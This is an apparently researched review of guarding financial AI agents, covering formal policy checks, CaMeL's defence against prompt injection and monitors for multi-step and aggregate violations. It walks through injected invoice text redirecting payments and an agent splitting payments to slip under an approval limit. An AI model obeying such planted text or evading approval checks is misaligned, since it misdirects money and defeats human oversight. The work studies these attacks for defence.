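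The researchers tested five models from the Qwen family on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agents made at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy and changed data in 1,390 runs without the guard, and none with it. When the guard told agents which rule they had broken, they completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without a guard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When it refused calls without giving a reason, the figure fell to 68.9%, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

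The absence of violations is expected by design, because the researchers counted violations of the same Lean policy that the guard enforced. They also had a language model judge the runs against the original English policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the guard and 6.5% of runs with the guard and its explanations. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements that the Lean policy left out, or false records that a customer had confirmed an action.

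Speed was not a serious obstacle in these studies. AgentSpec took one to three milliseconds to evaluate a rule, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds per task. Sankar and colleagues checked their proofs when they built the policy, so the guard did not have to construct any while the agent ran.

They also built a search for small changes that would make a refused call acceptable, and tested it on recorded refusals. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by values in the call, with a median search time of two milliseconds. A firm should be careful about which changes it allows, because reducing a $60,000 payment to $50,000 would satisfy the approval rule but underpay the supplier and avoid the review the firm wanted.

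### What the English leaves open

The guard code and the Lean statement for the $50,000 rule agree with each other, but both settle questions that the English leaves open.

| Question | What the code and the Lean statement assume | A payment that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Does the limit apply to other currencies? | Only the number matters | £45,000, worth $58,500 at $1.30 to the pound |
| Do fees count? | No | $49,990 plus a $25 fee, so $50,015 leaves the account |
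| Can the approver be another agent? | Yes, if it has a different ID | $60,000 requested by one agent and approved by another |
| Does "second approver" mean that two people must approve? | No, one approver besides the requester is enough | $60,000 requested by an agent and approved by one employee |

Lean would accept a proof of compliance for all four payments, even though the firm may have wanted to stop every one of them, because Lean does not check what the firm intended. It can reject invalid code or a proof with a missing step, but if Aristotle mistakenly wrote 500,000 as the limit, Lean would accept it.

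The firm can close these gaps with a more precise rule. The rule might convert every payment to dollars at that morning's exchange rate, add the fees and require approval from two employees if the total is above $50,000. But the check would then depend on an exchange rate, a fee schedule and a list of employees. If the list wrongly included an agent's service account, the agent could supply one of the two approvals, and the payment would break the rule even though the proof was valid.

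*PolicyBank* (2026) calls the difference between the policy an agent receives and the policy its firm needs a "policy gap". The English text may omit something that experienced staff take for granted, so the gap can exist before anyone translates the policy, and even a perfect translation would reproduce it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an ideal test of whether the English and the formal policy allow exactly the same actions in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can carry out this test directly, because ambiguous English doesn't give one answer for every action. Somebody with authority over the policy has to decide whether the £45,000 payment needs approval.

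### Checking the translation

A model that translates a policy into formal rules may leave out a requirement, add a rule that the text does not support, or get a condition wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore proposes that reviewers confirm that every relevant requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate written policies into the policy language Cedar. An ordinary program checked for invalid code, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a language model compared the rules with the original text. The researchers then applied the results to recorded runs of agents working with medical records, using a policy of 88 rules and adding some rules from existing software.

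On ordinary tasks, the combined rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. A rule requiring confirmation before any change was among those that blocked actions most often. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high blocking rate as a sign that their method covers much of the policy. But the study did not measure whether agents could still do useful work, so the rate could also mean that the rules were too strict. The researchers warn that developers may turn off protections that block too much.

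Sankar and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a second benchmark, which included finance, using a policy that let agents read records but not change them. Attacks in which the user gave the agent malicious instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy, which the guard applied correctly, ruled out most of the work.

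A language model is not a reliable final judge of a translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that model judges caught obvious fabrications but missed subtle distortions, although some of its samples were small. A model can still help find questions to ask a person.

Comparing several translations is another way to find such questions. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) groups translations with the same logical meaning to select training examples for a smaller model. A firm could adapt the idea by asking different models or programmers to translate a rule independently. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, could then look for a payment that one version allows and another refuses.

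If one version of the $50,000 rule counted fees and another did not, the solver could produce a case on which they disagree, such as a $49,990 payment with a $25 fee. A compliance officer who can't read Lean could still say whether that payment needs a second approver. But if every translator ignored currency, the versions would agree on a £45,000 payment and the solver would not flag it. Since models can share mistakes, at least one of the translators should be a person.

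The people who own the policy should also write test cases before they see the translated rule. For the treasury agent, these could include a payment of exactly $50,000, a payment in pounds, a payment approved by its requester and a payment approved by another agent. If the same model writes both the tests and the code, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. In the IBM study, models revised the guards using model-generated tests, yet even the best guards failed 18% to 25% of the human-written tests.

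Every change to the policy requires a new translation and another round of tests. If a firm updates the English but not the guard or Lean rule, the system will keep enforcing the old policy, and every proof will still succeed. Guda and colleagues' lending agents similarly kept following a superseded policy. To prevent this, the firm can record which version of the policy each check came from and keep a new version from taking effect until somebody has approved the matching check.

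## A banking agent that reads untrusted documents: the CaMeL design

Even a correctly translated rule can allow a payment to the wrong party. Suppose the treasury agent opens an invoice to find the amount due, and somebody has added text that the model treats as an instruction to pay $48,000 to another account. Nobody at the firm asked for this payment, but the gateway's amount checks allow it because it is below the $50,000 limit and fits within the daily total.

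Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the invoice as text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains, has no formal way to separate instructions from data. An attacker can plant instructions in any invoice, email or web page the agent might read. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model sometimes followed the planted instructions, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

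The treasury agent's second rule, which allows payments only to approved payees, would block a payment to a stranger but not one to a listed supplier or client who planted the text. A payee list also blocks some legitimate payments. When *aiAuthZ* (2026) added one to a small set of simulated banking tasks, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked a first payment to a new payee.

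A successful attack can also cause a lender to break the law. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the actual reasons for the decision. Guda and colleagues point out that the stated reasons can be false if planted text changed the decision.

### Planning before reading

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed dividing the agent's work between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The first model plans and calls tools. Only the second model reads untrusted material, and it cannot call tools.

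This division protects the plan but not the data that the plan uses. If the plan is to pay whatever account the invoice names, an attacker only has to change the account number. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, also tracks where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), who extended the system in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

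1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the agent reads any untrusted material.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted material when the program needs something from it, and returns a value in a set format, such as a number or an email address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its sources and with who may see it.
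4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a short Python function that allows or denies the call, based on its arguments and their tags.

The policy check is a hard control, since it is ordinary code outside the models. The payment gateway checks the values of the payee and amount, while a CaMeL policy can also check where those values came from.

### One invoice, step by step

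Suppose an employee asks the treasury agent to pay Harbour Office Supplies the amount due on invoice 417. The planning model might write this program:

```python
invoice = read_file("invoice-417.txt")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Total due?", invoice, Number)
payee = find_approved_payee("Harbour Office Supplies")
send_payment(payee, amount)
```

The interpreter reads the file, tags its contents as untrusted, and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns 6,000. That number keeps the untrusted tag because it came from the invoice. The interpreter then gets the supplier's account from the firm's own payee list and runs the payment policy.

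| Part of the payment | Where it came from | Can text in the invoice change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | The program | No |
| Payee's account | The user's request and the firm's payee list | No |
| Amount | The invoice, through the quarantined model | Yes |

If an attacker plants an instruction in the invoice to pay somebody else, the planning model never receives it. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it has no tools and can return only a number, so the worst it can do here is return the wrong amount.

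Whether the interpreter allows a payment with a wrong amount depends on the policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a strict policy under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. It would make the interpreter refuse to pay invoice 417, even if the invoice were legitimate, unless the employee stated the $6,000 amount in the request.

A firm could write a looser policy that accepts an amount from an invoice if that amount matches the firm's own purchase order. This policy would allow the $6,000 payment but block a $9,000 payment on the same order.

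Guda and colleagues' lending system used a similar reading step, which passed only the required fields of each document to the model. They warn that an attacker can still put a crafted value in one of those fields.

### The exact guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means that the agent's tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. The second is that the interpreter enforces the firm's policy on every tool call.

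So nothing written in an invoice can add a tool call to the treasury agent's program, and the interpreter blocks any payment whose details come from sources the policy doesn't allow. This guarantee holds as long as the agent can reach the bank only through the interpreter, the user's request is trustworthy, and the interpreter tags data correctly.

A program with many branches gives an attacker more actions to choose from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an extreme case from tests of CaMeL, in which the task was to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tool ran. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies switched off.

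Garby and colleagues also found errors in the tagging. For example, when a program inserted an untrusted value into a piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. Another error can leak secrets. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a client's balance is above a certain amount. If the balance is lower, the interpreter skips that line and adds no tag, but the unchanged variable still reveals that the balance is low. Schneider identified this limit for monitors that observe only one run.

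CaMeL has no proof that its tagging is sound. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a programming language for agents and proved, in Lean, that its interpreter tracks these influences. Their proof allows for what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

The guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. When one CaMeL agent sends another a request that includes text from a document, the receiving agent treats all of it as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that text planted in the document can then take over the receiving agent. In their tests of groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% when the agents sent instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

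### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases that pair a task with an attacker's goal. The banking part has 11 tools, 16 tasks such as paying a bill, and nine attacker goals. Code checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

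*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate in the original evaluation as 67%. Two later studies used newer models. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran all 97 tasks with and without CaMeL, while Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Model | Comparison | With CaMeL and its policies |
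|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 | Sonnet-5 | 86.6% (no defence) | 64.9% |
| All 97 | Haiku-4.5 | 77.3% (no defence) | 73.2% |
| 16 banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (policies off) | 37.5% |
| 16 banking tasks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% (policies off) | 37.5% |

The banking figures are imprecise because there are only 16 tasks, which Garby and colleagues ran three times each. But the drop has a plausible cause, since many banking tasks require the agent to act on something it has read. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent payment. The payment should change from 1,100 to 1,200, but CaMeL refused the change with both models in Sharma and colleagues' tests. The new amount depends on the notice, which is one of the places where AgentDojo plants attacks.

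With the policies on, no attack succeeded in Garby and colleagues' finished banking runs, though about a third of the runs did not finish. With the policies off, five attacks succeeded in 622 finished runs, so most of the protection came from planning before reading. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the program for the user's task did not require the calls that the attacker needed. The policies added protection in the remaining third, where the attacker could misuse a call that the task required.

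These were standard attacks, and a determined attacker would design new ones for CaMeL. Sharma and colleagues instead tested whether CaMeL would allow the calls an attack needs if the agent proposed them. CaMeL would have allowed them for 16 of 609 attacks. It also refused about 41% of a separate set of calls that the agent was entitled to make.

A different policy can let agents complete more tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compared two policies on AgentDojo. Agents completed 33.2% of tasks under a policy from FIDES, a related system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), and 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both.

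Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model could approve particular uses of untrusted data before reading any of it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

CaMeL also costs more to run. Tallam and Miller point out that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. For a version that operates a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) puts the overhead at 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text. The extra cost would be small next to a misdirected payment of $48,000, but it would matter more for a firm that processes thousands of small invoices.

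### What lies outside the guarantee

CaMeL does not check whether a document is true. A supplier can send an invoice for goods it never delivered, and the agent may pay it even if the invoice contains no planted instruction. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent exploited this gap. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The original CaMeL paper excludes this case from the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop. The treasury agent's fourth rule helps because it requires a delivery record from a source other than the supplier.

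The user's request can also be wrong. If an employee names the wrong supplier, the planning model will write a program that pays the wrong supplier, and every value in it will have a trusted source. Tallam and Miller add that an attacker may trick an employee into giving the agent a harmful request. For instance, if an employee copies a supplier's email into the request box, the system will treat that untrusted text as trusted. A firm could reduce this risk by having employees attach such emails as files.

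A policy that accepts any amount from an invoice lets a supplier inflate its bill, but rejecting all such amounts blocks much of the agent's work. Tallam and Miller warn that a large firm may need policies for hundreds of tools, and that policies written by different teams can become inconsistent. Each policy also applies to a single tool call, as Nikolaou and colleagues note, so it may not be able to express a requirement that covers the whole task.

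When a call breaks a policy, CaMeL can block it or ask the user to confirm it, TechSpot reports. Asking allows some tasks that blocking would stop, but a user who sees many requests may start to approve all of them, as people do with other frequent warnings. In the rent example, the request should show the old payment, the new payment and the notice so that the user can compare them. The firm can also ask for confirmation only when the user is likely to know the answer, and block all other calls that break a policy.

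The agent's written answers are another gap. CaMeL controls the data that goes into tools, but Tallam and Miller point out that planted text can survive in a summary that an employee reads and acts on. An employee who gets a supplier's new bank details from such a summary should confirm them by calling the supplier on a number the firm already has.

### Training a model to ignore embedded instructions

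A firm could instead use a model, such as Meta SecAlign, that its developer has trained to ignore instructions in the material it reads. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks. The model completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, more than CaMeL completed in the later tests without attacks.

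Training is a soft control, so its success rate depends on the attacks people try. Over 200 independent attempts, a model that follows only 0.5% of planted instructions will probably follow at least one. CaMeL's protection of the plan does not weaken with repeated attempts, as long as its assumptions hold.

A trained model can do some work that CaMeL cannot, because it can change its plan after reading a document. *Kairos* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its benchmarks because CaMeL sets its program before the task begins. An agent investigating a disputed invoice, for example, may need to read the supplier's first email before it can choose which records to check.

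The two methods also work together. Training the quarantined model this way should make it return fewer altered amounts, and the interpreter still prevents it from changing the payee. The firm could use CaMeL for the treasury agent's routine payments, where the steps are known in advance. It could give disputed invoices to a trained agent that can read the firm's records but has no access to the payment tool, and have an employee make any resulting payment.

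## Workflows that break a policy although every step complies

CaMeL's policies and a guard that compares each payment with a $50,000 limit both check one tool call at a time, but many of a firm's rules cover a series of actions. Suppose the treasury agent owes one supplier $120,000 and sends three payments of $40,000. Each is below $50,000, so none needs a second approver, and together they fit within the $200,000 daily limit. Every check gives the correct result, but the firm pays $120,000 without anyone's approval.

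A workflow can break a policy without anyone intending it. After a refusal, the agent may have found that smaller payments go through, or the supplier may have sent three invoices.

### A running total for each payee

The gateway can catch the split by applying the limit to everything a payee has recently received. Let *T* be the total the firm has sent to the payee in the past seven days, including payments on their way, and let *a* be the next payment. The payment needs a second approver if

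*T* + *a* > $50,000.

| Payment | *T* before it | *T* + *a* | Limit on each payment | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Second $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | Pass | Hold for approval |
| Third $40,000, if someone approved the second | $80,000 | $120,000 | Pass | Hold for approval |

If the payment total restarted at midnight, the agent could pay $40,000 just before and another $40,000 just after. A rolling seven-day total prevents that, but it would still miss payments of $40,000 made every eight days. A longer period catches slower splitting but also holds more legitimate payments, such as those to a supplier that delivers several times a week. The firm could set higher totals for such suppliers, or add up the payments on each purchase order.

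### Compositional policy violations

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines this failure by three conditions. Each step has a check that covers only that step, each step does its job and passes its check, and the sequence as a whole breaks a policy that applies to the workflow. In one of the paper's examples, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in a day, each within the $100 limit, and the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

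The paper argues that improving a single-step check cannot make it catch a violation in which every step complies, because no single step contains the evidence. This is true almost by definition, since a check that also reads the running total is no longer a single-step check. The more practical part of the paper sorts these violations by the information the checks lack.

| Type | What goes wrong | Repair |
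|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | No check covers the total | Add a check on the total |
| Threshold laundering | The amount changes after the check | Repeat the check before the final action |
| Authority creep | Earlier steps lower the count that decides who must review a case | Recount from the original evidence |
| Context collapse | A chain of summaries drops facts the reviewer needs | Decide from the original documents |

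The paper illustrates threshold laundering with an insurer that must refer an account to a manager if its losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the losses to $285,000, but the workflow doesn't repeat the check and the insurer quotes a price automatically. A payment gateway avoids most such cases because it runs its checks immediately before the money leaves.

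The example of authority creep is less convincing. An insurer must escalate any application with three or more problems, and this one starts with four. One step matches two addresses to the same property, another removes a duplicate loss, and a third uses judgment to dismiss a small discrepancy in floor area. One problem remains, so nobody escalates it. But Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error does not count as authority creep. If the address and the duplicate were plain errors, the application had only two real problems and the policy did not require escalation. The example works only if those steps also involved judgment.

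Context collapse, in which repeated summaries lose important facts, can undermine human approval. In the paper's example, an application contains five facts that together call for a referral, among them a large loss "under investigation". One summary keeps the loss but drops the words "under investigation". Only one of the five facts reaches the underwriter, who approves the application, even though each summary was a fair account of the one before it. Kurady and colleagues cite a study of financial documents by Lee and colleagues in which such qualifying facts fell from 25% to 9% of the content after one round of compression. Similarly, a treasury agent could tell an approver about a $60,000 invoice but omit that the firm disputes it.

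The paper proposes detecting all four types with a system that keeps a complete record of each workflow and recalculates every figure from the original evidence. It reports no experiments, so it gives no data on how often step-level checks pass a violating workflow or how many violations the system would find. The insurance cases are invented examples.

Kurady and colleagues list several ways the detector could fail. If a step deletes a problem instead of marking it as resolved, no later check can recover it. Recounting "material" problems requires judging which ones are material, and a language model doing this might repeat the mistake of the model it is checking. To detect context collapse, the system has to make the decision again from the original file, which costs almost as much as having a person make it.

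### Totals that are not shared

A running total works only if it includes every payment to the payee. Suppose the firm has two treasury agents, each with its own gateway and totals, and each can send the supplier $40,000 without approval. If the supplier also has two bank accounts and the gateways keep a total for each account number, the firm has four totals, and $160,000 can go out in four payments without approval.

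The firm therefore needs one total per supplier that both gateways use, and a reliable record of which accounts belong to which supplier. Kurady and colleagues point out that logging cannot correct a total built on the wrong identities. Two companies with the same owner may count as one payee for some rules and two for others, so somebody has to decide how each rule treats them.

Showing agents their shared running total does not reliably keep them within a limit. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested a team of three agents with a combined limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs when the agents could not see the current count, and in four of five when they could. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Five runs per version are too few to show whether displaying the count helped a little.

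Heng also proves that a program can always choose a permitted action only if, for everything it might observe, at least one action is permitted in every situation that fits the observation. For example, suppose a gateway cannot read the other gateway's total. The supplier may have received nothing, in which case a $40,000 payment can go out, or it may already have received $40,000, in which case the payment needs approval. Only holding the payment is acceptable in both situations. Without the shared total, the gateway can guarantee the rule only by holding every payment that might break it.

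A better model does not remove this limit. In another of Heng's experiments, a model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the event that determined the right answer. With the event hidden, it solved 12 to 17, close to the one in three expected from guessing, even when it reasoned longer or took a majority vote.

### Two requests at the same moment

As with the daily limit, two payments that arrive together can both pass the check on a shared total, even when their sum exceeds the limit. Suppose the supplier has received nothing this week, and agents A and B each request a $40,000 payment to it.

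| Step | Agent A's payment | Agent B's payment | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway reads a total of $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Gateway reads a total of $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $40,000 is within the limit, so it passes | | $0 |
| 4 | | $40,000 is within the limit, so it passes | $0 |
| 5 | Gateway sends it and records $40,000 | | $40,000 |
| 6 | | Gateway sends it and records $40,000 | $40,000 |

The supplier has received $80,000, but the record shows $40,000, because each payment added its amount to the zero it had read earlier. The wrong total would allow another $10,000 through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes the same error between copies of a budget. Each copy reads that one unit is left and spends it, and the copies then all show a balance of zero, which looks correct.

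The remedy is again a single indivisible step, which checks the total and reserves the amount before the payment goes out. In a database, one statement can do both:

```sql
UPDATE payee_totals
SET total = total + 40000
WHERE payee = 'Harbour Office Supplies'
  AND total + 40000 <= 50000;
```

The database locks the supplier's row while it runs the statement. Agent A's request raises the total to $40,000. Agent B's request waits, and the database then compares the new total of $80,000 with the $50,000 limit and changes nothing. The gateway sends a payment only if the database reports a changed row, and otherwise holds it for approval. Only this statement can raise the total without an approval, and it never raises the total above the limit, so unapproved payments cannot add up to more than $50,000 however many requests arrive together.

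*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compares ways of enforcing a shared budget for agents' spending on model use. Three agents ran at once on a budget of 60 units, and each call cost 23. When the program checked the budget before each call but recorded the cost afterwards, all three calls passed and the agents spent 69 units. They overspent this way in all 30 trials, but in none when the program reserved the cost under a lock or gave each agent a separate share. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error works but don't measure how common it is. Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed overspending incidents suggests that agents' budgets fail in practice, although the incidents have several causes and come from public bug reports, which cannot show how many systems are affected.

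Reserving money for a payment is easier in one respect than reserving it for a model call, because the gateway has the amount in advance. Khan's program had to estimate the cost of each call and usually reserved far more than the agent spent.

The gateway cannot safely cancel a reservation when the bank does not answer. Suppose it reserves $40,000, sends the payment and hears nothing for a minute. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have paid and its reply may be late. If the gateway cancels the reservation and the payment went through, the agent can spend the same allowance twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* explains that waiting longer cannot establish whether the bank paid. The gateway has to keep the reservation until the bank confirms that it has not made the payment and will not make it later.

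If the gateways might lose contact with the shared database, the firm can divide the allowance among the agents in advance. Four agents with $50,000 each cannot spend more than $200,000 in total, even if they cannot communicate. But one of them may have to refuse an urgent $60,000 payment while the other three have spent nothing.

### Rules about order and time

Other rules depend on the order of events. An agent might have permission to release a client's withdrawal, and the client's request might be genuine, but releasing the money before approval still breaks the rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that ordinary access permissions can block a type of action but not a sequence of actions. In tests, Sankar and colleagues' Lean guard stopped 411 calls because they came at the wrong point. In most of these, the agent acted before confirming the customer's identity or reading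 the relevant record.

Linear temporal logic, a notation from software verification, can state such rules exactly. "No release before approval" becomes

¬*release* W *approval*.

The sign ¬ means "not", and W, called "weak until", means that the condition on its left must hold until the event on its right happens. If approval never comes, the agent must never release the money.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a monitor called TRAC that checks rules of this kind. A labeler turns each step of the agent's work into simple facts, such as "approval given". The monitor then reduces the rule to what the rest of the run must still satisfy. When the agent reads a withdrawal request, the rule above does not change. If an employee then approves, nothing is left to satisfy and the monitor reports success. If the agent releases the money before approval, no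 later event can repair the breach and the monitor reports a violation.

The monitor can also report that a rule is undecided. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a duty to pay every valid invoice eventually. This duty has no deadline, so it stays undecided while an invoice is unpaid.

One evaluation compared TRAC with language-model judges, which read an agent's whole log and looked for violations. The logs came from a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and simulated science experiments, not from finance. TRAC, using a small language model to label events, matched or beat judges built on much larger models. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble following events over time as well as recognising them.

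Further tests on artificial logs support this explanation. Smaller models began to make mistakes on a simple rule when the two relevant events were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The largest models handled the simple rule but also got worse on a complicated one. The models tested include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

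Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's reports of success and violation are correct if the labels are correct. In their main test, ordinary code supplied perfect labels, and TRAC used them to produce the answer key. The test therefore does not compare code with small models as labelers. It also scores the judges by how TRAC counts repeated violations, which may differ from a reasonable reading of the English rule.

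For the treasury agent, code can supply most of the labels, because a release is a tool call and an approval is a database record. The gateway can then refuse a release that comes before its approval as reliably as it refuses a large payment. But for a rule such as "warn the client about the fee before releasing the money", a model may have to judge whether a sentence counts as a warning. Even though the logic is exact, the result can be no more reliable than the model's judgment.

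Another problem with the formula is that it treats *approval* as a single event, so one client's approval would permit every later release. The rule should require each withdrawal to have its own approval before release. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a richer logic that can refer to particular items and times, and concludes from tests on recorded attacks that what the log contains matters as much as what the rule language can express. If the log records an approval without the withdrawal's number, no rule can match the approval to the withdrawal.

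*Sapien* (2026) applies such rules before each call. In one example, the agent must list the past week's transactions before it can send money. It can then pay only a sender in that list, and only an amount that appears there.

An approved action can also be reversed later. Heng tested customer-service agents on tasks in which something silently reversed a change the agent had already made. Agents with checks only at the time of each call scored 0.07 out of 1. When the surrounding software detected the reversal and notified the agent, the score was 1. A bank agent that freezes a suspicious account would need similar follow-up if another system could lift the freeze.

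### Fair steps and an unequal result

Some rules concern the combined result of thousands of decisions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) examines lending, where each automated decision-maker can pass its own fairness check while the lender as a whole approves one group less often than another. The paper proposes an architecture called ARIA and presents two simulations with invented data. The researchers work at Santander's AI laboratory, but they do not claim that the bank uses ARIA or that it would work in practice.

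Their main example concerns applicants with little credit history, whose ability to repay is harder to estimate. Each decision-maker calculates a cautious score,

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts against an applicant. The local check asks only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision. In the simulation, the uncertainty is 0.65 for people with short histories and 0.30 for the others, and λ starts at about 0.3. If two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60, the one with the short history scores about 0.41 and the other 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.45, only the second gets the loan, although the check finds nothing wrong.

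Although the two groups were equally creditworthy, the average gap in their approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points over 400 steps, and no decision-maker failed its check. Much of that growth came from the simulation's design, which kept raising λ. The decision-makers were also formulas, not language models, so the 41-point gap can't be used to estimate the size of the effect at a real lender.

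This example also does not depend on having several agents. A single decision-maker using the same formula would produce a gap, and a check on its approval rates would reveal it. The researchers acknowledge that the example mainly concerns shared signals and uneven data.

A chain of agents can produce an unacceptable result even when each agent's own result is acceptable. Suppose three agents check an applicant's documents, income and credit in turn. Each passes everyone from one group and 95% of the applicants who reach it from a second group, and the firm allows each agent a gap of five percentage points. All three comply, but only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the second group passes every check, so the combined gap is about 14 points.

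### Why one decision cannot settle it

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants with long credit histories and 500 of 1,000 with short ones, a gap of ten percentage points. If a policy forbids a gap that large, the violation can't be traced to any one of the 500 rejections in the second group, because reversing any 50 of them would cut the gap to five points. Whether the pattern is acceptable depends on all 2,000 decisions and can't be determined from a single rejection.

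A gateway could track each group's approval rate and block any rejection that would widen the gap between groups beyond five points. With only 20 applicants in each group, however, a single decision moves a group's rate by five points. Even with 200 in each group and a true approval rate of 50% for both, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five points roughly three times in ten, so the gateway would often block rejections because of random variation.

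It would also correct the wrong cases. The next applicant from the disadvantaged group would get a loan because of the current total, even if they couldn't repay it, while people the lender had wrongly rejected earlier would get nothing. If the groups were defined by race or sex, deciding an application by the applicant's group could itself be unlawful discrimination.

The lender instead has to measure results over a period and change the process that produces them. ARIA would respond to a widening gap by reducing the agents' authority, isolating them or shutting them down. In the lending simulation, reducing the authority of some decision-makers and correcting their behaviour held the gap at 5.2 points, slightly above the five-point limit. The simulated monitor could read the true gap, but a real lender would have to estimate it from incomplete records, sometimes without knowing which group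 an applicant belongs to.

The other simulation tested whether a monitor could warn of trouble before a prohibited kind of decision became common. One monitor counted only prohibited decisions, and another compared the whole mix of decisions with the mix the firm expected. The broader monitor typically gave 65 steps of warning, and the narrower one gave 12. By design, the mix of permitted decisions shifted first in the simulation, and only the broader monitor could detect that shift. If a real system moved straight to prohibited decisions, the broader monitor could lose this advantage.

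## Approval tied to one exact action: SAGE-Fin and signed payment mandates

A check can give the right answer and still be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose the small broker has another agent that answers clients' questions. At 11:50 a client asks what a $400,000 trade will cost. The agent looks up the fee schedule, finds a promotional rate of 0.10% and works out a fee of $400. At noon the promotion ends and the rate returns to 0.25%. At 12:05 the agent promises the client a fee of $400, although the fee is now $1,000.

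The schedule was accurate when the agent read it, so a check for invented facts would find nothing wrong. Permissions can become outdated in the same way. A manager might approve a trade in the morning, and the agent might place it in the afternoon, after the client's account has lost half its value. An agent can also use a permission for the wrong purpose, for example by treating money set aside for an order as permission to send the order.

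*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as cases where an agent mistakes context, the information it works from, for the authority to act on it. The paper's system, SAGE-Fin, ties each permission to one exact action and checks the permission again when the agent uses it.

### From a proposal to a receipt

SAGE-Fin handles the fee promise in six steps:

1. Ordinary code turns the agent's proposal into a "typed candidate". This record states the kind of action (here, a fee quote), its content, the client it concerns, how firm a commitment it makes and what evidence it needs. The code rejects any proposal it cannot parse.
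2. The system looks for the evidence. A fee quote needs a current fee schedule and the client's current pricing tier. If either is missing or out of date, the system records it as "coverage debt".
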